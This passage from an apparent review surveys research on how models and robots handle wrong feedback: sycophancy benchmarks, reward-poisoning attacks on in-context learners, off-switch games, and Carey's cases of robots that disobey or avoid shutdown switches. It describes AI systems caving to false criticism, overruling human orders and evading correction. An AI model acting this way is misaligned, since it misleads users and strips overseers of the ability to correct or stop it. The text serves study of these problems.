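When told an answer was wrong, the model abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its right answers across the three stages and corrected about 6 percent of its wrong ones. If the final model responded to a real user in the same way, then by the formula above the user would have to be right about 78 percent of the time for the criticism to improve the model's accuracy.

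Aneesh and colleagues argue that an ideal model would ignore these messages because they contain no information about the reaction. But the model had no way to detect this, and most of its answers were wrong, so some doubt about them was reasonable. Its revisions were the clearer failure. Answering again from scratch lost fewer right answers than revising after being told "wrong", and it corrected almost three times as many wrong ones. The most common answer among nine attempts was right 54 percent of the time. The model could therefore have used its own repeated attempts to check the criticism.

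The final stage of training raised the share of right answers that the model abandoned from 22 to 32 percent, even though this stage rewarded correct answers, not agreement with users. The researchers suspect that the model never learned when and how to revise, since only 11 percent of the reasoning examples it imitated contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". They trained the model only once, so another run might give a different result.

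Stronger models seem to withstand false feedback better. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models from 2025 twenty attempts at each question. The feedback was always "correct" or always "incorrect", whatever the models answered. The table compares their accuracy under this feedback with their accuracy when they used their own.

| Feedback | Competition maths: GPT-5 mini | Competition maths: o4-mini | Graduate science: GPT-5 mini | Graduate science: o4-mini |
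|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 93.3% | 91.1% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Always "correct" | 90.0% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

GPT-5 mini lost very little accuracy. On the maths test, which had only 30 questions, its losses amounted to one question or less. In maths, false praise hurt o4-mini more than false criticism did. Tu and colleagues suggest that praise led the models to accept their first answers, whereas criticism made them check their work.

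These scores probably overstate how well the models resisted, because they come from the best of the twenty rounds. A model that reached the right answer in round 3 and gave it up in round 4 would score the same as one that kept it. Constant criticism also encourages a model to try new answers, which gives it more chances at a good round. False feedback did not stop GPT-5 mini from finding right answers, but the experiment doesn't show how often the model abandoned them.

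### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user against the evidence. One cause is training on human approval, which can teach a model that agreement is rewarded even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

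Newer models still often fail to challenge false statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements in five languages. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources about it, or a professor asked for academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3 percent of their replies to the students and professors. Most models pushed back more often when asked directly, so in the other prompts they often failed to use knowledge they had.

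A model's objection can also be too soft to notice. In the same study, 29.4 percent of the replies to students and professors mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1 percent. Usually, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back said outright that the statement was false. In a study with 300 people, some replies that contained a correction still came across as neutral or as agreement. A user who gets such a reply may remain just as mistaken and may repeat the claim.

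The models objected less to a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. This is partly sensible, since textbooks are usually more reliable. But it is a mistake when the model can identify the statement as false, because its own confidence should then outweigh the source's reputation.

These prompts tested how a model handles false claims in questions, which is not quite the same as handling feedback on its answers. But both require the model to use its knowledge when a person contradicts it.

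### Training on good and bad persuasion

Early systems that learned to use written feedback had little in their training that would teach them to reject it. In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) built FBNet, which corrected a language model's step-by-step plans for everyday tasks. If a plan had someone drive before getting into the car, a user could write "get in a car before driving", and FBNet would propose an edit. Its 843 training examples paired faulty plans with feedback that people had written about those faults.

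FBNet produced exactly the expected edit in 38 percent of test cases, compared with 3.5 percent for a version that received no feedback. With irrelevant feedback taken from other plans, the figure fell to 3 percent. The researchers concluded that no feedback is better than misleading feedback. However, a system that ignored irrelevant feedback would have scored about 3.5 percent, so the result can't show whether FBNet followed the bad feedback or ignored it. FBNet also stored feedback for later use, and Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning from written feedback, that poor feedback in a model's memory spreads mistakes to later tasks.

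One way to teach a model to reject bad feedback is to include such feedback in its training data. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) did this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They generated branching conversations in which language models disagreed about a question and tried to persuade each other. They scored each reply by whether the conversations that followed ended in the right answer, and trained models to prefer the replies with higher scores. The same model therefore learned to keep its answer in some conversations and change it in others.

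Training models both to resist and to accept persuasion gave the best overall results. Models trained only to resist it became worse at accepting good corrections, and models trained only to accept it became easier to mislead. The combined training also made teams of models more reliable, with the stronger model consistently raising the weaker one's performance. Without the training, a strong and a weak model working together could perform at either one's level, depending on which answered first.

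This is good evidence that training can improve both measures together. But scoring the conversations requires questions with known answers. The persuaders were also language models, and people who misunderstand a task may argue for their mistakes differently.

### Training against corrupted rewards

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, tried a similar idea with numerical rewards. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its weights stay fixed during a task, and it chooses actions based on a record of its earlier actions and rewards.

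During training, attacker programs learned to alter the rewards so that the model would choose badly, while the model learned to identify the best action from the altered record. In the main test, the model chose among five slot machines 500 times, and an attacker could alter the reward on 40 percent of the turns. The table shows the *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best machine.

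| Method | Honest rewards | Trained attacker | Random bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained against attackers | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Same model without that training | 11.5 | 63.6 | 37.2 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 8.7 | 106.3 | 34.2 |
| A method that ignores each machine's extreme rewards | 15.8 | 86.0 | 31.8 |

Training against attackers cut the regret they caused by more than half, but it gave no protection against random bias, which shifted each machine's rewards up or down by a fixed, randomly chosen amount. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to expect what deliberate attackers must do to make it choose badly, which is to make good machines look bad or bad ones look good. In a related task with ten options, the trained model did slightly better under attack than with uncorrupted rewards, possibly because the attack itself gave it useful information.

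This limits what the result implies about human teachers, who rarely try to cause harm. Their systematic errors are more like the random bias, because they recur in the same situations but have no purpose. In the slot machine task, training did not help with errors of that kind.

The method also requires someone to know the best action during training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced the best machine with the second-best in 30 percent of the training answers, the trained model's regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

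### Tracking where a report came from

Repeated criticism should keep lowering a model's confidence only if each comment reflects a new check. In the opening example, each independent "wrong" from a user with 70 percent accuracy multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 3/7. A model that starts at 90 percent confidence would fall to 79, 62 and then 41 percent, so it should accept the criticism after the third comment. But if one user says the same thing three times without checking again, the model should stay at 79 percent, because the second and third comments add no evidence.

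Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to make this distinction. Each prompt contained reports about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve was open, along with each source's past record and whether a report described a new measurement or passed on an earlier one.

The right update depends on the source's record. If a source has made c correct and w incorrect measurements, its next report multiplies the odds of its claim by (c + 1)/(w + 1). For a source that has been right eight times and wrong twice, the factor is 3. If three other people pass that report on, the factor is still 3. If three different sources with the same record make their own measurements and agree, the factor is 27. If one source makes three separate measurements that agree, the factor is 16.5, because an unreliable source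 would make all three less trustworthy.

Ordinary training rewarded the models for giving the right probability for each prompt. The new method also compared a model's answers to related prompts. It penalised the model if its answer changed when someone passed on an old report, or if a new measurement had the wrong effect on its answer.

After eight rounds of repeated reports, the ordinarily trained models had shifted by about 1.0 to 1.1 in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50 percent to about 74 percent. With the new method, the shift was only about 0.1, or from 50 to about 52 percent. These models still responded to new measurements about as accurately as before, so they hadn't simply stopped responding to evidence. When two prompts differed only in whether a report was a copy or a new measurement, the ordinarily trained models' responses differed by 3 to 7 percent of the correct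 amount, compared with 77 to 78 percent under the new method.

This method addresses the problem of apparent agreement between teachers, but only if the model knows how their opinions are connected. The prompts in these experiments always gave that information correctly. But three people who watched the same misleading video may each believe they reached their conclusion independently, and nothing in their comments would reveal the common source. The method also can't detect a mistake in the original measurement.

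### Learning when to stop asking

A learner can also reject a poor teacher by no longer asking for advice. In *Ask-AC*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) let a reinforcement learner choose at each step whether to act on its own or ask an adviser and do what the adviser recommended. The learner used the task reward to update both its behaviour and its tendency to ask. If asking led to good results in a situation, it became more likely to ask there again.

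The learner also trained on the adviser's recommendations, which taught it to handle those situations alone, so it asked less over time. When its predictions of future reward suddenly became less accurate, for example because the task had changed, it began asking more in the situations where its predictions were worst. With a good adviser, it needed on average about a ninth as many answers as a learner that received advice at every step, and it learned slightly faster.

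The team then made the adviser recommend a random action some of the time. When more than 40 percent of the advice was correct, the learner did at least as well as one with no adviser. With worse advice, it still avoided being badly misled. Liu and colleagues explain that the learner asks less when asking doesn't help. However, it also asks less over time with a perfect adviser, so asking less doesn't by itself show that the learner has recognised a bad adviser.

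The learner follows and trains on every recommendation it receives, without checking whether each one is right. The task reward protects the learner from bad advice, as in several of the filters.

The learner decides separately in each situation whether to ask for advice, so it could in principle handle systematic errors. A coffee robot might stop asking about the capsule holder but keep asking about the cup, provided it could tell from the missing coffee that the advice had failed. The experiments included only random errors, so this is untested.

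### When a student overrules a weaker teacher

The methods above deal mostly with feedback that a model reads or requests. A model can also disagree with the labels used to train it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels would copy the mistakes in them. They trained a weak model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a stronger model on the results. They measured success by:

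gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student is right 75 percent of the time, and the same student would have reached 90 percent with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. It recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

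A strong student can do better than its teacher because it learned a lot in earlier training. The labels mainly show it which task to perform, and the true pattern may be easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes. But the student can still memorise those mistakes. In some experiments, its accuracy peaked early in training and then fell as it began to imitate them.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a second term to the training loss:

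loss = (1 − α) × loss on the teacher's label + α × loss on the student's own best guess

A larger α gives more weight to the student's own predictions, so the student can keep a confident prediction that contradicts the label. With this change, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap on the language tasks. The extra term also reinforces the student's confident mistakes, which is the same risk that comes with a filter that compares feedback with the learner's beliefs.

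Like the classifier in a filter, the student copies systematic errors more easily than random ones. For example, if the teacher always labels long answers correct, the student can learn that rule. The student also has little basis for rejecting errors that it shares with the teacher. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, a language model readily learned wrong answers that it had produced itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that student models gained more from a weaker teacher model when the two differed more. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so shared errors may become more common as models improve. Human teachers may have an advantage because their mistakes probably differ more from a model's.

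A student model can outperform its teacher without rejecting any of the teacher's labels. In the chemistry study, a larger student predicted 79 percent of reaction products correctly after training on reasoning written by a model that scored 57 percent on its own. But the teacher had the correct product when it wrote each explanation, and the student trained on that product as the answer, so the student had no wrong labels to reject.

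A strong model can also receive a weaker model's judgements as input, without any change to its weights. Tu and colleagues found that GPT-5 reached 74.5 percent accuracy on olympiad mathematics problems when GPT-5 mini judged its answers, and 82.8 percent when it received correct verdicts. GPT-5 may have scored lower with GPT-5 mini's judgements because it followed some bad ones, or only because they gave it less useful information.

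### Whether learned rejection carries over

A model that has learned to resist one kind of bad feedback may not resist another. The clearest evidence comes from the slot machine experiments, where the attackers in training altered each machine's rewards by a fixed amount. When Sasnauskas and colleagues later used attackers that adapted to the model's choices, the trained model's regret rose from 22.8 to 88.1, which was not clearly better than the 97.9 of the model without this training.

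Training against the adaptive attackers reduced the regret they caused to 37.1, but raised the regret from fixed attackers to 38.0. It also raised the regret under honest rewards to 21.3, compared with 13.8 for the model trained against fixed attackers. Preparing the model for a wider range of deception made it less effective when the rewards were honest.

The models' ability to discount repeated reports carried over better. Huang and colleagues tested them on new subjects, source names and wordings, and on longer chains of reports. In each of these tests, the models trained with the new method responded to new evidence more accurately than the ordinarily trained ones. But when the sources' records and the starting probabilities differed from those in training, they gave less accurate overall probabilities than the ordinarily trained models did.

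The results probably differed because the prompts in the second experiment always identified which reports were copies, so the model could learn a rule that applied to any subject. The slot machine model had to infer the deception from the rewards, and a new attacker produced different patterns in them.

Resistance also varies between languages. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, four of the seven models were less likely in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English to say outright that a statement was false. A developer who tests rejection only in English could therefore overestimate how well it works in other languages.

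This training is also limited by what the model knows. In Chain-of-Experience, models did better at mathematics and coding when they used their own feedback, but most did worse at questions that required information from outside their training data. Tayal and colleagues similarly report that models correct themselves poorly if the critic has the same blind spots. Training a model to keep its answer when challenged is unlikely to help in subjects where it can't tell whether it is right, and may make the model harder to correct.

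The evidence is weakest for new users. In the experiments with repeated reports, the new sources were invented names with accurate records attached, but most real users have no record. None of these studies trained a model on the mistakes of one group of people and then tested it on feedback from another. Such a test would need to include both false criticism and valid corrections, because a model that had only learned to reject criticism would look successful if all the criticism were false.

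## Errors a learner cannot detect, and the case for obeying feedback it doubts

To reject wrong feedback, a learner has to compare it with something else, such as a task reward, another teacher's opinion or its own knowledge. Sometimes everything the learner can observe fits a mistaken teacher as well as a correct one, and then no method can detect the mistake. The learner's doubts can also be wrong, so some researchers argue that it should usually obey feedback it doubts.

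### Two worlds with the same feedback

Suppose the coffee robot can use paper cups or china cups. A person presses "right" whenever the robot picks paper and "wrong" whenever it picks china. The person may want paper cups, or may want china cups and have mixed up the buttons.

| Choice | Feedback | Value if the person wants paper | Value if the person mixed up the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper cup | "right" | 1 | 0 |
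| China cup | "wrong" | 0 | 1 |

If the robot picks paper for a share x of its drinks, it earns an average of x in the first world and 1 − x in the second. The two averages add up to 1, so the robot can't earn more than one half in both worlds. More feedback doesn't help, because the person presses the same buttons in both worlds.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It distinguishes the true reward of each state from the reward the learner observes. For any world with true rewards R(s) between 0 and 1, it constructs a mirror world with true rewards 1 − R(s) and errors that produce the same observations. A learner behaves the same way in both worlds, so over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. If any pattern of errors is possible, every learner's worst-case regret is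 therefore at least half that of the worst possible learner.

In one of their examples, a house robot's faulty sensor reports the maximum reward whenever the robot stands in the shower. The robot could bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking.

The theorem implies that detecting wrong feedback always depends on some assumption about how feedback goes wrong. Averaging, for example, assumes that most signals are right, and REPaIR assumes that the task reward is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out learning from people, because it allows for every conceivable error, including many that no teacher would make.

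Some plausible assumptions about errors are too weak to protect a learner from large losses. Everitt and colleagues also examined worlds in which errors affect only a few states and many states are truly rewarding. A learner that treated the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward could still lose almost all the reward available. It settled in the state that looked best, and nothing it observed could rule out that this state's reward was false.

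### Assumptions that make errors detectable

A learner can detect more errors if it can check a state's reward from other states. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, at most one of which distorts the rewards observed there. The learner observes a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If it can see each reward only from the state itself, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If it can see both rewards from both states and the observations agree, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other values would require both states to distort what it observes.

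More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can find every state's true reward if it can observe each reward from a state it knows to be trustworthy, or from more than 2q states when at most q of them distort rewards. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. If at most one of the coffee robot's cameras is faulty, three views of the capsule holder are enough. They consider their assumption natural for faulty sensors, and suggest that other assumptions probably suit human misjudgements better.

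When a learner can't cross-check its rewards, it can still limit the damage by choosing at random among the options that look good, a method called *quantilisation*. In an idealised world where a share c of the states have false rewards and good states are plentiful, the average loss is at most 1 − (1 − √c)². If one state in a thousand has a false reward, this bound is about 6 percent of the maximum reward.

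Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one square whose observed reward was 1 but whose true reward was 0. With four good squares worth 0.9 each, a standard learner earned an average true reward of about 0.01, while quantilising learners earned 0.67 to 0.77. With only one good square, the quantilising learners earned 0.05 to 0.38. Quantilising never identified the false reward, and it worked best when good squares outnumbered the false one.

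Errors are also easier to detect if they are abrupt. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the designer can supply a distance d between any two states, and that true rewards never differ by more than this distance:

|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

They also assume that false rewards break this rule more badly than any true reward does. Their algorithm ranks the states by how badly their rewards break the rule and marks those rewards as false, starting with the worst, until no conflicts remain. It then replaces each false reward with the lowest value consistent with the others.

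In one test, the true reward on a five-by-five grid rose from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal, but two corners showed 11 instead of 6. True rewards on neighbouring squares could differ by at most 1, so an 11 beside a 7 was suspicious. An ordinary learner went to a false corner and earned a true reward of 48. The new method earned 64, as much as a learner that saw the true rewards, although it needed about 1.8 times as many attempts. It also earned 64 on a second grid where the best route crossed a false square, even though this broke a condition of the team's proof.

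Human errors are often consistent with one another rather than abrupt, so the algorithm could miss them. For example, a person who thinks the spout is two centimetres left of its real position will praise a whole group of neighbouring wrong positions. True rewards can also change abruptly, since a cup slightly out of place may catch no coffee at all, and the algorithm could mark a correct reward as false.

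### Goals and mistakes

Even a complete record of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they want. If someone says "right" every time the coffee robot closes the capsule holder empty, they may be unable to see inside it, or they may want hot water. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns what someone wants into what they do. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes.

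Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. A person may be rational and want exactly what they do, may want the opposite and choose the worst action every time, or may want nothing and act out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching the person for longer can't show which is correct.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out these three absurd explanations. They are among the simplest if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A sensible explanation also has a counterpart that reverses both the goals and the planner and is about as simple. These results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that sensible explanations are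 more complex than the absurd ones because they have to specify people's many biases in detail.

They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People share many such assumptions, which is why they often agree that someone has made an error. An independent check also depends on a normative assumption. A sensor that detects full cups can expose a teacher's mistakes only if someone has assumed that the teacher wants full cups.

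Milder versions of the problem arise even without absurd explanations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example in which an adviser who always wants the same action, but sometimes recommends another by mistake, gives the same advice as one who varies the recommendation on purpose. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is best under two goals, seeing a person choose it can leave an assistant unsure which goal the person has, however rational the person is.

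### When a robot should let a person decide

If a learner can't be sure whether a person is mistaken, it may be better to let the person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain exactly what that is.

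Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an action is worth 4 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 on average. If the robot instead waits for the person to decide, and the person always decides correctly, the action will go ahead only when it is worth 4, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

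If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 2.4 − 4e, so the robot should wait as long as e is below 40 percent. A robot that is 95 percent sure the action is good expects 3.6 from acting and 3.8 − 4e from waiting, so it should wait only if e is below 5 percent. In both cases, the robot should wait if the person's accuracy exceeds its own confidence, and the same comparison applies to a language model told that its yes-or-no answer is wrong.

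Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar rule for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

benefit of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here, s measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the true value of the action, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more useful when the robot is uncertain and the person is perceptive. In the paper's example of the opposite case, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

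The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. For example, it may be 95 percent sure that an action is good when such actions are good only 60 percent of the time. If the person errs 20 percent of the time, the robot expects to earn 3.6 by acting and 3.0 by waiting, so it acts at once. On average, acting will earn it 0.8, when waiting would have earned 1.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

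*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original model's assumptions about beliefs and human error typically unrealistic, and solves the game for arbitrary ones. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examined several other models of imperfect human decisions and confirmed that an AI system will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

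### What happens when the robot's model is incomplete

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, apply similar reasoning to a robot that receives many orders. In each round, the robot can choose among several actions, each with features such as speed or noise. The value of an action to the person is a weighted sum of its features, but only the person knows the weights. The person orders an action with a probability proportional to:

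exp(value of the action / β)

If β is close to zero, the person almost always orders the best action. With a larger β, the person makes more mistakes, though serious mistakes remain less likely than small ones. The robot estimates the weights from the orders it has received, then chooses the best action under that estimate, whether or not the person ordered it.

Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* as the average extra reward the robot earns compared with always following orders. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best policy earns at least as much on average as always obeying, and is the same as always obeying only if the person never makes mistakes. As the robot learns the weights, it ends up following only the orders that are best. It eventually gains more from disobeying a person who makes more mistakes, but those gains take longer to appear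 because that person's orders reveal less about the weights.

A robot has reason to obey orders it doubts when its model of what people want is wrong. Suppose the coffee robot can pour at three evenly spaced speeds, and its model assumes that people care only about speed. Whatever weight it gives to speed, it will rate the fastest or the slowest option best, so an order to pour at medium speed always looks like a mistake. But the person may want medium speed because it makes the least foam. The robot will overrule the order no matter how many times the person repeats it.

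Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features. Robots whose models lacked some relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary, but they still gained from disobeying and eventually gained as much as a robot with the correct features. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

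Learning can also remove concepts that the learner needs to understand a correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a self-modifying system might discard concepts such as consent because they seem unnecessary for earning reward. Later corrections about consent would then look like noise to the system.

Milli and colleagues recommend that the robot use the *maximum likelihood estimate* of the weights, meaning the weights under which the person's orders would have been most probable. A robot that does this will follow the first order it receives if any possible weights make that order the best choice. It also doesn't need to know how reliable the person is, because assuming the wrong β multiplies all the weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The policy that would be best with a correct model lacks this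 protection against a wrong β. But the result applies only to errors that follow the formula above, so it offers no protection from a person who repeatedly misjudges the same situation.

The team also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to take the same action. If the model is complete, the actions should almost always match, so a robot that often finds a mismatch keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features, without making the others perform worse.

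Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders. For now, they recommend that robots err on the side of obedience, because models of human preferences are likely to be incomplete.

### Carey's counterexamples

A robot that decides when to obey needs a sound model even to recognise that it should obey. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how programming errors can undermine this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general setting behind these models, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward but has to infer it from what the person does.)

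In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In 10 percent of cases, a programming mistake reverses a sign, and the robot calculates 54 instead of −50. A faulty robot then believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the person orders. The 5 percent chance that the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50 adds an average loss of 2.5, which is larger than the 2 the robot can gain at best.

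Carey then considers several ways of adding an off switch:

| Design | Average result with the person's best orders |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Negative |
| The robot always shuts down when told to | 0.9 |
| As above, but the robot can avoid the place where the switch works | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| As above, with a reward equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down, if avoiding the switch costs a little | Positive |
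| As above, if avoiding the switch earns a little | Negative |

The second design works because the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys. A large reward for shutting down fails because it leads robots that work correctly to shut down too. Matching the reward to what the robot would lose by shutting down makes it indifferent to being switched off, so even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch can lead it to do so.

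Carey also gives a counterexample to Milli and colleagues' ten-order check. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad one when it chooses between them. The person orders the good action, the robot records an order for the combined action, and its model predicts every order perfectly. The robot passes the check, stops obeying and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action was to shut down, the robot may ignore that instruction permanently.

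These examples prove that such failures are possible but not that they are common, since Carey chose the 10 percent fault rate for illustration. Carey proposed a small, separately verified module that can shut the system down even if the rest of its program is wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not describe one in detail.

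### Asking and objecting

The main argument against obedience is that it passes on the teacher's mistakes. If a person is right 80 percent of the time, a robot that always obeys can be right no more often. If it also learns from the wrong orders, it may keep making the same mistakes after the person has left. Designers of robots that can refuse have therefore looked for responses between obeying and refusing outright.

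*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor telling a robot to carry a crate that exceeds its weight limit. The robot can lift the crate anyway, explain that doing so might hurt someone, or offer to fetch a dolly. People rate each response for qualities such as appropriateness and trust. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) similarly recommends that care robots disobey harmful requests but suggest an alternative where possible. Neither approach ensures that the robot is right to object. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, point out that machines also make mistakes, so people should sometimes reject a machine's disobedience.

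Asking the person is often a good compromise. The coffee robot could say that the capsule holder is empty and ask whether the person wants hot water. The answer helps the robot tell a goal from a mistake, if it can assume that the answer reflects what the person wants. But asking takes the person's time. In the off-switch example, a robot that is 95 percent sure gains only 0.2 by waiting for a perfectly rational person, so it shouldn't ask if the interruption would reduce the payoff by more than that. The original model doesn't include any such reduction. The learner could also wait for more comments before responding, but it may keep making the same mistake in the meantime.

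Asking can also be the wrong choice when the robot knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the original model to such cases. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether it is for an old or a new operating system. Only the person knows which system the computer runs. The four combinations of code and system are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

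| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the person should approve only on the new system, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational, always asking may not be the best policy.

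Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, there is always a best policy in which the person makes the decision. This is an argument for assistants that explain their objections. But partial explanations can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

### Declining to learn and resisting correction

A learner can doubt feedback without resisting the person who gives it. If someone says "stop" while the coffee robot is pouring, the robot can stop at once and still decide later that the comment is weak evidence about how to make coffee. If it learns nothing from the comment, its future behaviour stays the same, but the person can still stop or change the robot, which resistance would prevent.

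Safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it does not resist in this way. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses Soares and colleagues' definition, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The definition covers changing the system's preferences as well as shutting it down.

Some research aims to keep interruptions from changing what an agent learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent as *safely interruptible* if it accepts interruptions but still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning, for example, uses the estimated value of the best next action, even if someone forced the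 agent to take a different one. Sarsa learns from the action the agent took, so interruptions can change what it learns.

The off-switch model takes the opposite approach, in which the robot accepts the person's decision because it considers the decision informative. This robot may stop obeying once it decides that interruptions are uninformative, while a robot that never learns from interruptions may have to be stopped at the edge of the table every day.

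Abstaining from feedback can also amount to resisting it. If feedback is the only way to change a learner, a filter that rejects a hundred valid corrections has much the same effect as a robot that blocks an update. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the system's owner a separate command that bypasses the filter. The filter could then discard thanks from customers who cannot see that an agent has failed, while the owner could still stop or retrain the agent. The owner may sometimes use the command to impose a mistake, but can use it again to undo the damage.

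## Do recurrent networks resist sparse wrong feedback?

Recurrent networks can learn to withstand misleading signals, but whether they do depends on their training. It is therefore only partly right to argue that they need no special defence against occasional wrong feedback because the information already in their hidden state can outweigh a single bad signal. No published experiment appears to have compared them with other networks on sparse wrong feedback from people.

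The argument also applies only when feedback is an input to the network. If feedback changes the weights instead, the hidden state doesn't protect the network. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so one bad update can alter its behaviour throughout a task.

### How a hidden state dilutes a wrong signal

The simplest recurrent memory is the running estimate m from the averaging view. Each new signal f, +1 for "right" or −1 for "wrong", moves it by a fraction a of the difference, so the new value is:

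m′ = (1 − a)m + af

Suppose the coffee robot has received so much praise for using paper cups that m is 1, and it keeps using them as long as m is positive. The table shows what happens if the person then says "wrong" once by mistake, and if they really have changed their mind.

| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| m after one mistaken "wrong" | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| m after one more "right" | 0.82 | 0.52 |
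| m after three more "rights" | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| "Wrongs" needed to switch after a real change of mind | 7 | 1 |

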